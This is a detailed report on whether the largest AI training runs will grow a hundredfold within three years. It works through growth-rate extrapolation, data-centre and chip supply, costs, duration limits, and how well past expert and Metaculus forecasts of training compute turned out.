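| Yearly growth | Increase over three years | Record in July 2028 (FLOP) | Date when the record reaches 100 times Grok 4 |
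|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 64x | 3.2 × 10^28 | November 2028 |
| 5x | 125x | 6.3 × 10^28 | May 2028 |
| 6x | 216x | 1.1 × 10^29 | February 2028 |

These rates are the centre and ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval. The dates differ by only nine months, but at 4x a year the largest training run would reach a hundredfold increase about four months after the three-year deadline.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, provides a partial test of the three growth rates. Extended to that month, they give a record of 2.5 to 3.9 × 10^27 FLOP, which is 2.7 to 4.4 times the model's reported total of 9 × 10^26. The record would now have to grow 8.8x a year to reach 100 times Grok 4's training compute by July 2028, unless a developer has trained a larger model without disclosing it or the reported total is far too low.

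At 4x growth a year, whether the record grows a hundredfold in the three years from GPT-6 Astra's release to September 2029 depends on whether it returns to its earlier trend. If growth restarts from GPT-6 Astra, the increase is 64-fold. If the record instead returns to a line rising 4x a year from Grok 4, it will reach 176 times GPT-6 Astra's total. At 5x a year, the two assumptions give increases of 125-fold and about 440-fold, both more than a hundredfold. A fitted line cannot show whether the shortfall in 2026 was a chance gap between large runs or the start of slower growth.

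The interval from 4x to 6x also makes the projection look more certain than it is. If that interval were the only source of uncertainty, growth would have about a 72% chance of reaching the 4.64x a year needed for a hundredfold jump in three years. But the interval describes the average trend, while the projection compares two single runs, one at each end of the three years. If records scatter around the trend line with a standard deviation of a factor of two, the chance falls to about 58%. That estimate still assumes that the trend continues and that the record follows the same trend as the top five models, which it hasn't done since GPT-3.

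Epoch AI showed that projecting growth of 4x to 5x a year from GPT-3 gives roughly the right compute for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra, but this is a weak test because the data behind those rates included both models. Epoch AI also fitted only models released up to June 2020 and got 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for the ten largest. In 2020, projecting those rates over three years would have given an increase of 33-fold to 330-fold. The record rose 68-fold from GPT-3 to mid-2023, which is within that range, but the range was too wide to show whether a hundredfold jump would occur.

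A projection of this kind assumes that whatever drove past growth will continue. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that this method cannot be used to predict a breakthrough or a plateau. OpenAI similarly warned in 2018 that past trends could not show how long growth would last, though it thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon. Over the next three years, the record for training compute at most doubled.

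Some changes in the trend are foreseeable, but only with information beyond the fitted data. Epoch AI, for example, estimates that longer training runs supplied about a third of the growth since 2018 and that overall growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Other changes depend on decisions inside companies, and nobody could have predicted GPT-5's smaller training run from a line fitted in early 2025. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that developers were using much of their compute on experiments to find better training methods. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has described such experiments as essential before a long pretraining run. They could lead to larger runs later or keep making smaller ones good enough.

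## Forecasting the next jump from chips, money and time

A training run 100 times the size of Grok 4 would use about 6.3 million H100-equivalents for almost nine months. The largest AI data centre had about 1.5 million in November 2026, and Epoch AI expects the largest to have 3.7 million by January 2028. Forecasters who work from chips, money and time can make such comparisons years ahead, whereas extending the fitted growth rate of 5x a year doesn't show where the compute would come from. The most detailed recent forecast of this kind predicted the supply of chips accurately but greatly overestimated how many a developer would use in one run.

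### What has driven the growth

The compute used in a single run is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the training time and utilisation. The growth rates of these factors multiply in the same way, so the measured rates should multiply to about 5x a year.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, or grew 2.5x a year, with the number of chips and the speed per chip each growing about 1.6x a year. Utilisation can add little, since large runs already reach 30–50% of a possible 100%. Epoch AI fitted a line to the training times of 38 language models, each among the five largest of its time, and found that training time had grown 1.4x a year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3x to 1.5x). Together, hardware and training time give growth of 2.5 × 1.4 = 3.5x a year, well short of 5x.

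Newer data narrow the gap. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3x a year. Multiplying by 1.4 for duration gives 4.6x a year. Developers can also spread a run over several clusters. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5 and Google did it for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

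*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of the final training run grew 2.4x a year from 2016 for models among the ten largest of their time. This cost includes energy and the value the hardware lost during the run. Under the paper's assumptions, hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as newer chips do more for the same money, so a run of a few months costs only a small part of the purchase price. GPT-4's run cost $40 million on this measure, while the hardware cost $800 million to buy.

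Performance per dollar has grown about 1.37x a year, the rate that *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) takes from Epoch AI's dashboard. The 2.4x already includes longer runs, because a longer run uses up more of the hardware's value, so it should be multiplied only by 1.37, which gives 3.3x. Multiplying by the 1.4 for duration as well gives 4.6x, which looks like a good match but counts the longer runs twice. The price of the cluster doesn't depend on how long the run lasts, so its growth, which Cottier and colleagues found to be 2.5x a year, can be multiplied by both 1.37 and 1.4.

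| Starting point | Calculation | Implied growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of leading supercomputers | 2.5 × 1.4 (duration) | 3.5x |
| Capacity of the largest site since August 2024 | 3.3 × 1.4 (duration) | 4.6x |
| Cost of the final run since 2016 | 2.4 × 1.37 (performance per dollar) | 3.3x |
| Cost of the final run since 2020 | 3.5 × 1.37 (performance per dollar) | 4.8x |
| Purchase price of the cluster | 2.5 × 1.37 × 1.4 (both) | 4.8x |

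*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) gives both rates for the final run, 2.4x since 2016 and 3.5x since 2020. The second covers the same period as the 5x growth reported by Epoch AI, so the factors account for the observed total since 2020, within their errors. On a logarithmic scale, nearly three-fifths of the growth in the last row came from spending more on hardware, and about a fifth each came from performance per dollar and duration.

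Performance per dollar may now be improving faster. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown 1.49x a year since 2023, though it was almost flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

### The limit on duration

A developer that starts a long run commits itself to the algorithms and chips of that day. By waiting, it could use better ones. Epoch AI's central estimates are that algorithms improve 3x a year and hardware 1.35x for the same money, so each day of training achieves 4.05 times as much if the run starts a year later. Suppose the developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and trains for the last L years before it. The result is then proportional to

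L × 4.05^(−L)

which is largest when L = 1 / ln 4.05 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. That is Epoch AI's figure for the longest worthwhile run, with a 90% interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months. Faster progress in algorithms makes the limit shorter. At 6x a year, it would be under six months.

If run lengths keep growing 1.4x a year, they will reach the limit in May 2027, though the interval for that date is August 2025 to September 2029. On this trend, a typical frontier run lasted about 6.9 months when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so run lengths could grow only another 1.25x before reaching the limit. If they stopped growing there and the other factors kept their pace, the record for training compute would rise 57-fold in the three years after GPT-6 Astra. A hundredfold rise would require the hardware used for a single run to grow 4.3x a year instead of about 3.6x.

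OpenAI may be able to increase its training compute by more than the trend suggests. The reported compute and chip count for GPT-6 Astra imply only two or three months of training at full speed, so an 8.6-month run on the same cluster would use around three or four times as much compute.

Developers can get around the limit by adding new chips during a run, which is why Epoch AI left growing budgets out of its main calculation. They can also keep training an existing model for years. Under Epoch AI's counting rule, this could raise the record even if no single stage lasted longer than nine months.

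### What the largest data centre could train

The largest AI data centre is Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis. Epoch AI estimates that it has 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. Rounding to 1.5 million chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, and assuming 35% utilisation, a run of 100 days gives:

(1.5 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.35 × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) = 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP

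The total for a 100-day run is 13,000 to 15,000 times that of AlphaGo Zero, five times the reported total for GPT-6 Astra and nine times that of Grok 4. A hundred times Grok 4 is 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 11 times the 100-day total. Extending the run to 8.6 months would bring the total to 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP, still short by a factor of four.

Colossus 2 reached this size too late for the second hundredfold jump, since a 100-day run starting in November 2026 would end in 2027. With the 1.1 million H100-equivalents it had in August, the site could have performed about 4.2 × 10^27 FLOP by early December. So the hardware alone doesn't rule out a Grok 5 training run more than 10,000 times the size of AlphaGo Zero's. But SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) warns that owners can divide a data centre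 among many users and tasks.

A record run can use well below the largest site's capacity, as GPT-6 Astra did. Its 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs equal about 250,000 H100s, which was the whole capacity of OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas at the start of 2026. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, then had the equivalent of 470,000 H100s.

### What 100 times Grok 4 needs by mid-2028

Three years after Grok 4's release is July 2028. The table gives the cluster that could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP at the speed and utilisation used in the last example. Total power includes cooling and other overheads, which add about 30% at the sites Epoch AI tracks.

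| Length of run | H100-equivalents | Power for computing | Total power | Cost of the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 16.5 million | 7.3 GW | 9.5 GW | $300–440 billion |
| 180 days | 9.2 million | 4.1 GW | 5.3 GW | $170–245 billion |
| 262 days (8.6 months) | 6.3 million | 2.8 GW | 3.6 GW | $115–170 billion |

The power figures assume 0.44 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the ratio implied by Epoch AI's projections for Hyperion, a site that Meta is building. Colossus 2 needs almost twice as much per H100-equivalent. The cost figures are based on New Carlisle, which Epoch AI put at $35 billion when it had 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of power. The lower costs use the resulting $32 billion per gigawatt. The higher costs use New Carlisle's $50,000 per H100-equivalent, reduced to about $27,000 to allow for two years of improvement at 1.37x a year. *Sovereign by necessity?*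 puts a one-gigawatt data centre at nearly $40 billion, which falls between the two.

Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly halve the chips, power and cost in the table if utilisation stayed the same.

The run itself would cost much less than the cluster, which its owner could use for years afterwards. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, or $2 an hour. At 35% utilisation, 5 × 10^28 FLOP takes about 40 billion H100-hours, which would cost $79 billion at that rate. Three years of improvement in performance per dollar would reduce this to between $24 billion and $31 billion. An estimate based on Grok 4's cost per operation, which implies higher utilisation, is $15–19 billion. If training budgets grew 2.4x a year from Grok 4's, they would reach only $6.8 billion by then, while growth of 3.5x a year would bring them to $21 billion. The jump therefore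 requires budgets to keep growing at their faster, post-2020 rate.

The sites for such a run are partly visible already. Epoch AI's table of present and planned data centres lists three that would take the record:

| Site | Expected date | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Goodnight (Google DeepMind) | October 2027 | 2.0 million |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | November 2027 | 3.5 million |
| Hyperion (Meta) | January 2028 | 3.7 million |

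If Meta used all of Hyperion for one training run from January to early July 2028, the run would use 2.1 × 10^28 FLOP, or 43 times as much compute as Grok 4. Training with 8-bit numbers could raise that to 85 times. Both figures fall short of a hundredfold jump, and both would be lower if the site were ready even a few months later.

These plans also imply slower growth. The record would rise from 1.5 million to 3.7 million in about 14 months, doubling roughly every ten months, compared with every seven since 2024. Companies may announce larger sites, but Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 2.1 years to build, so a site that wasn't under construction by mid-2026 would probably open too late.

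The remaining option is to link several sites. The sites where Epoch AI's table lists OpenAI as a user add up to about 5.3 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, including 2.0 million in the United Arab Emirates. That is close to the 6.3 million needed for the longest run in the table above, but such a run would have to begin in October 2027 to finish in time. OpenAI would also have to take every chip away from its customers and researchers. A hundredfold jump from Grok 4 by July 2028 is therefore unlikely, mainly because too little of the hardware will be ready early enough.

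### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2018, Carey started from OpenAI's finding that the largest runs doubled in size every three and a half months. He put AlphaGo Zero's cost at about $10 million, including experiments, and calculated that the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A technology company that could spend $20 billion on one experiment could sustain this growth for 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government, spending 1% of GDP, could sustain it for five or six years. A thousandfold gain from specialised chips might extend that to ten years.

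Carey makes a small arithmetic error by subtracting a yearly rate from a number of years. Costs would actually rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.3 years, which makes each of his limits a few months earlier. The larger problem for anyone using the forecast was that affordability didn't determine when growth stopped. The record for the largest training run barely moved for almost three years from 2017, at a small fraction of the spending Carey thought possible. He had presented his dates as upper bounds and said growth could stop sooner if AI research proved less useful than expected.

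Lohn and Musser (2022), of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, extended the same trend from a later start. On that trend, the cost of one model would exceed US GDP in June 2026, or only 11 months later if compute per dollar doubled every two years. By December 2025, a single run would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Because growth is so fast, an error of a factor of ten in the number of chips would shift that date by just a year.

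Lohn and Musser were right that training compute couldn't keep growing 10x a year. They noticed that GPT-3 had already fallen below that trend, and estimated that even a trillion-parameter model released in October 2021 would have been a year behind it. They also estimated the next jump well, calculating that a model with 100 times GPT-3's parameters would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days, or 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. But they expected future progress to depend far more on efficiency than on large increases in compute. Their argument against 10x a year didn't rule out growth of 4x or 5x, and the record for training compute rose about 500-fold in the three and a half years to Grok 4.

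Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) asked whether the slower rate, which it put at 4x a year, could physically continue. It estimated the largest run that each of several constraints would allow by 2030:

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across linked US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
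| Chips available for training | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays in passing data between chips | – | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, with power the first limit reached. It based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit numbers to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times what Llama used, or about 6 gigawatts.

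Data center construction has since gone at least as fast as Epoch AI assumed. Colossus 2 passed one gigawatt in 2026, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2.3 gigawatts in 2028. The largest training runs, however, have grown by less than 4x a year. At that rate, growth from Gemini 1.0 Ultra would give 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP in September 2026, more than twice GPT-6 Astra's reported total. Starting from Llama 3.1 405B would give 7 × 10^26, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's total, but Llama 3.1 405B wasn't the record holder.

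Even if Epoch AI's estimate is right, a hundredfold jump may not come by 2029. If the largest training run grows 4x a year and reaches 2 × 10^29 FLOP in autumn 2030, it would be at 5 × 10^28 FLOP a year earlier, only 56 times the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra.

Data could also become a constraint sooner than power. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a mixture-of-experts model trained with 4 × 10^27 FLOP would ideally use 400 trillion tokens, more than the roughly 240 trillion in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Developers can, however, repeat text several times with little loss. The ideal amount of data rises with the square root of compute, so a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP would ideally use about 1,400 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's range for 2030 includes that amount, but only by counting repeated text, images and video.

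### The AI 2027 compute forecast

Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) supplied the hardware projections for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. He estimated how many chips the world would make, what share the leading AI company would have and how much of that share it would use for training. His forecast is unusually easy to check because he gave numbers for each step. The later estimates of supply in the table come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

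| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World AI compute at the end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 20 million sold, perhaps 16 million in operation |
| Leading company's average in 2025 | 1 million H100-equivalents | OpenAI grew from 0.4 to 1.7 million |
| Leading company's compute costs in 2025 | $16 billion | $16 billion (OpenAI) |
| Largest run by May 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 4.6 × 10^26 (Grok 3) |
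| Largest run by February 2026 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) |
| Largest run by March 2027 | 2 × 10^28 FLOP | 9 × 10^26 so far (GPT-6 Astra) |

Dean's supply figures were close, but he overestimated the largest run by a factor of two within a month and a factor of eight within a year. He assumed that the leading company would use about 40% of its compute for training runs and put all of that into one model at a time. GPT-6 Astra's cluster was only about 15% of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Undisclosed runs or uncounted reinforcement learning could explain part of the eightfold gap, but probably not all of it.

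The same mistake could affect newer forecasts. In late 2025, Epoch AI calculated in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that the largest run could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years if trends held. That is ten times the size of GPT-6 Astra's cluster, and little more than a year of the forecast period remained when Astra was released.

### Competition for the same chips

Chips used for a record run can't be used at the same time for experiments or to serve customers. Epoch AI estimated that training, experiments and inference (running finished models for users) each took roughly a third of the power used for AI. A later article, published in May 2026 and listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, found that user demand appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to meet it. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in 2026.

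In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, which is 30 times the estimated cost of training Grok 4. A company that uses such a cluster for its own next model gives up that rent, so it has to expect the model to earn more.

*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* models a company that chooses the amount of training compute that maximises profit, given how fast hardware and algorithms improve. Growth of 5x a year is too fast to maximise profit under most assumptions about how much customers will pay for quality. It is consistent with maximum profit only if further improvements keep nearly all their value to customers. This gives reason to doubt that such growth will last in the long run, but it is weak evidence about the next three years, because AI companies have so far raised money on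 expected future profits and compete to have the best model.

Better inference hardware could free some chips for training if demand doesn't grow enough to use the extra capacity. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6x in the year to November 2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6x, so each unit of compute can serve more users than before.

Another argument for a slowdown is that larger projects take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using the result. Renting a few thousand GPUs takes almost no time, buying tens of thousands takes about six months, building a very large data centre takes one to three years, and building a new chip factory takes four or five. Investors who want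 to see returns before they commit more money have to wait longer at each step. On this reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 rather than 2030.

Most evidence since then points to faster growth. The article forecast that Hyperion would pass 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it to reach 1.6 gigawatts in 2028. OpenAI's compute spending was growing 2.2x a year when the article appeared, and the company's president later testified that it would triple to $50 billion in 2026. According to the article, training runs could also keep growing 5x a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of the chips. GPT-6 Astra suggests that OpenAI has not yet done so.

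A short pause in training need not prevent a hundredfold jump within three years. At a steady 5x a year, the jump takes 2.86 years, which leaves about seven weeks to spare. OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning in August 2026 would fit within those seven weeks. Construction also continues while training stops, so a developer can resume on a larger cluster and catch up. A pause would prevent the jump if it came near the end of the three years, or if it led investors or governments to cut back on building. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists investor sentiment and tight regulation among the most credible reasons for growth to depart from its trend.

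### Whether the chips will exist by 2029

A hundredfold jump from GPT-6 Astra by September 2029 is easier than one from Grok 4 by July 2028, because developers have 14 more months and the target is less than twice as high. The run would need 9 × 10^28 FLOP, which would take 11.4 million H100-equivalents running for 8.6 months from December 2028. Whether one company could supply that many depends on its total computing capacity and the share it gives to the run. The table starts from the 1.7 million H100-equivalents OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

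| Share of the company's chips in the run | Total needed by the end of 2028 | Yearly growth needed from the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% (as for GPT-6 Astra) | 76 million | 3.5x |
| 30% | 38 million | 2.8x |
| 50% | 23 million | 2.4x |

All three growth rates are below OpenAI's recent 4x a year. Anthropic is also growing quickly, and spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than 20 times its total for all of 2023.

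The rest of the industry can't keep up, so the two companies are taking a growing share of the world's chips. At the end of 2025 they had 15–20% of the compute in operation. Epoch AI calculates that a 20% share would reach about 80% within five years if their compute grew 4x a year and the world total grew 3x. After that, continuing to grow 4x a year would require total capital spending on AI to more than double every year, from a level already close to $1 trillion. They would probably reach this limit after 2029, but companies may start to feel it earlier as they bid against each other.

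Money is already tighter for the firms that build the data centres. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow by the third quarter, so they would have to borrow or draw on savings. In an August case study of Anthropic, listed in its *AI data centers*, Epoch AI still concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

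Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limit chip production more than logic chips do. *Measured from the feed* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, but only 12% of its advanced logic chips. AI companies can't take much more packaging or memory from other industries, so growth depends on new factories. Output is still rising fast, though. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled in one quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents, and six quarters at that level would supply the 11.4 million. Worldwide, the capacity added each quarter has grown 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

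In a pessimistic case, spending on chips stops growing after 2026. If sales that year are 2.5 times those of 2025, and later sales rise only as fast as performance per dollar, the world will have bought about 160 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028. The run would need 7% of them. If it used 15% of its developer's chips, as GPT-6 Astra did, the developer would need almost half the world's chips, which is implausible. If it used 50%, the developer would need about 14%, which is within the 10–15% that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025.

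So the jump could happen even if the AI industry grows more slowly than it does now, provided that one developer puts a far larger share of its compute into a single model than OpenAI did in 2026. If spending and that share both stayed flat, the largest run would fall well short of a hundredfold increase. A gigawatt site takes 2.1 years to build, so most of the data centres for a run in December 2028 would have to be under construction around the end of 2026, when they should begin to appear in permits and satellite images.

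## Reading and scoring the forecasts of crowds and expert panels

Forecasters expected too much growth in training compute in 2019 and too little in 2022. Both times they seem to have extrapolated from the previous few years. Only one open forecast converts into odds of another hundredfold jump. It implies at most about a one-in-three chance of a run 100 times the size of GPT-6 Astra's by September 2029, and its forecasters made their last entries by March 2025.

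Most of these forecasts come from Metaculus, a website that lets anyone enter probabilities on a question and combines them into a community prediction. Others come from panels whose organisers choose the members. Many panels include superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

### What a question has to fix

Nobody can score a forecast of the largest training run unless the question specifies the unit, the deadline, the source of the estimate and what counts as one run. In 2019, forecasters who met online to work on questions about OpenAI's compute trend began by listing what was unclear. One asked whether the date of an experiment meant the day it finished or the day it was published. The organisers chose the date of the first public announcement. They counted only the training of one system, excluding the search for its design or settings,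 and followed OpenAI in ignoring numerical precision. They also accepted that some results might stay ambiguous.

The record can depend heavily on whether a training run is dated by when it finished or when it was announced. At the end of 2022, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 but not announced it, so the record for that deadline is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP using the end of training and 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP using the announcement, a factor of almost eight.

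Readers can also misread a threshold's notation. A Metaculus question on stolen AI models sets one threshold at "10e28" FLOP. In standard notation that means 10 × 10^28, or 10^29, but many readers will take it as 10^28.

The most carefully worded open question is RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), which asks about a training run of at least 10^27 FLOP before 1 June 2027. The organisers will use the developer's own statement about compute if there is one. Otherwise they will use Epoch AI's estimate, whatever its confidence grade, or consult experts if Epoch AI has stopped publishing estimates. The model must be published on or before 31 May 2027. The organisers will void the question if a model published before it opened turns out to have used 10^27 FLOP.

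These rules specify who decides the result, but it could still depend on how Epoch AI counts training compute. GPT-6 Astra's reported total is only 10% below the threshold, and its true total may be higher. The rules don't specify whether reinforcement learning counts, so that would also depend on Epoch AI's practice.

A question about a ratio also needs a fixed value for the baseline. Anyone who resolved "100 times AlphaGo Zero" from Epoch AI's current table, which apparently leaves out self-play, would date the jump to 2019 instead of 2023. A question can avoid this problem by stating the threshold in FLOP, which would be 9 × 10^28 for a hundredfold jump from GPT-6 Astra.

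A forecast can go unscored even when it turns out well. The Metaculus community gave 90% to a question on training runs above 10^26 FLOP (Metaculus, 2024). Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, four weeks before xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with well over 10^26 FLOP.

### How a forecast is scored

For a yes-or-no question, the simplest measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where yes is 1 and no is 0. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score instead. Its baseline score is

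100 × (log2(p) + 1)

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 50% scores 0, certainty in the right answer scores 100, and the penalty for confident errors has no limit.

| Probability given to "yes" | Outcome | Brier score | Baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | No | 0.16 | 26 |
| 50% | No | 0.25 | 0 |
| 70% | No | 0.49 | −74 |
| 95% | No | 0.90 | −332 |

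Metaculus averages the baseline score over the life of a question, so the last forecast can look better than the record as a whole.

For a quantity such as the size of the largest training run, forecasters give a full probability distribution. The logarithmic score compares the density they put on the true value with the density of a flat distribution over the allowed range. A score above zero means the forecast did better than the flat distribution. A rougher check uses only the lower and upper quartiles, the values that the forecaster gives the result a 25% and a 75% chance of falling below. Over many questions, half the results should fall between these quartiles.

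A single result proves little, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 70% will still see "no" three times in ten. If a crowd says 70% on questions where the true frequency is 50%, it would take roughly 40 independent questions to have a good chance of detecting the error. Fewer than ten resolved forecasts about the largest training run are available for judging these crowds, and several depend on the same events.

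### Forecasts from 2018 and 2019

The earliest of these questions used a threshold of 6.02 × 10^23 FLOP (Avogadro's number). That is about twice AlphaGo Zero's compute using the round baseline of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or nearly four times using OpenAI's lower figure.

In Metaculus' *Will an AI be trained using an Avogadro's number of operations*, 141 forecasters put the final chance of such a run before the end of 2018 at 40%. No such run appeared. A steady forecast of 40% would have received a baseline score of 26, but the community scored −11.4, the same as a steady forecast of 54%. The community forecast must have been above 50% for much of the time the question was open.

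Metaculus then asked the same about 2019 in *Will an AI be trained using an Avogadro's number of operations* (2019), which opened in January and closed in March of that year. Its 68 forecasters put the probability at 70%, but the question also resolved as no. The threshold was not passed until October 2021, when Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG, 22 months after the second deadline.

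Both forecasts were already well below OpenAI's trend. If the largest run had doubled every 3.4 months from OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero, it would have passed Avogadro's number of operations in spring 2018 and grown 200-fold by the end of 2019. If the two forecasts were calibrated and independent, there was an 18% chance (0.6 × 0.3) that both questions would resolve "no", so those outcomes don't show that the crowd was badly wrong.

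A mistaken estimate of AlphaStar's training compute probably raised the 2019 forecast. DeepMind showed AlphaStar in January 2019, months before publishing the full paper. Participants in the 2019 workshop believed its training had taken 10,000 to 25,000 petaflop/s-days, or 0.9 to 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, well above Avogadro's number. One of them noted that growth of 10x a year seemed to be holding up. Epoch AI now estimates that AlphaStar took 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1,300 petaflop/s-days, which is less than AlphaGo Zero.

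The same estimate also distorted a longer-range forecast. A commenter on another question started from 28,000 petaflop/s-days for AlphaStar, allowed for three more doublings, and expected more than 200,000 by July 2020. The largest run by then was GPT-3, at about 3,650, so the forecast was too high by a factor of about 55. AlphaStar's inflated figure accounts for much more of that error than the three doublings, which add only a factor of eight.

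The workshop's participants considered whether growth would stall. Separate questions covered whether the largest run would fail to double, to grow eightfold or to grow 32-fold during some two-year interval by 2024. Participants looked at the five overlapping two-year periods between 2012 and 2018. Compute had at least doubled in four, grown tenfold in three, and grown 32-fold in one or two.

Those frequencies apply to a single interval, but one slow interval out of several was enough to meet each question's condition. If each interval has a 20% chance of failing to double, the chance that at least one of two separate intervals fails is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. The next table applies the same calculation to each threshold, using the tenfold frequency for the eightfold question. Three participants gave final odds on the doubling question and two on the others.

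| Growth missing from some two-year interval | Participants' final odds | Odds from their own base rates | Outcome on later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 14–25% | 36% | Happened |
| 8x | 40–60% | 64% | Happened |
| 32x | 80–90% | 84–96% | Happened |

The record did not grow between October 2017 and October 2019. Even if we count only intervals after the workshop, it grew at most 1.9-fold from spring 2019 to spring 2021. The participants were right that growth would probably fall short of 32-fold at some point, but they underestimated the chance of a complete stall.

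One participant's estimate of 4x growth a year was at the low end of the 4x to 5x that Epoch AI recommended in 2024 after fitting far more data. He assumed that hardware performance per dollar and investment would each double every year. Performance per dollar has improved much more slowly, and spending has grown faster. He also had no way to tell when growth would resume.

### Metaculus' forecasts for 2022 and 2023

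In January 2021, Metaculus began asking for the record itself, in petaflop/s-days, at several dates. Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) belonged to a tournament with prize money that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had commissioned. Two of its dates have both a result and a forecast that clearly belongs to it:

| Date | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Result | Median divided by result |
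|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January 2022 | 7,700 | 17,000 | 37,300 | 13,500 | 1.3 |
| 14 February 2023 | 26,900 | 57,300 | 116,700 | 31,700 | 1.8 |

Both medians were too high, but both results fell between the quartiles. That is a good performance, especially since the second forecast was made about 22 months before its deadline.

The second result is 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, Epoch AI's figure for Google's Minerva. GPT-4, which OpenAI announced one month after the deadline, raised the record to about 243,000 petaflop/s-days. If the deadline had been late enough to include GPT-4, the crowd's median would have been too low by a factor of four instead of too high by a factor of almost two, and the result would have been more than double the upper quartile.

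A question in the group with a later date resolved at 321,000 petaflop/s-days, or 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Metaculus displays a median of 17,000 beside this result, but the same median, with identical quartiles and scores, also appears beside the result of 13,500, and it fits a forecast for January 2022. Anyone who scores the group from the displayed numbers without checking the dates would wrongly conclude that the crowd's forecast was too low by a factor of 19.

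Two questions are too few to reveal a general bias, but the tournament had 111. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. For each question, he found the percentile of the crowd's forecast distribution where the true value fell. If the crowd is unbiased, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and over the whole set they were.

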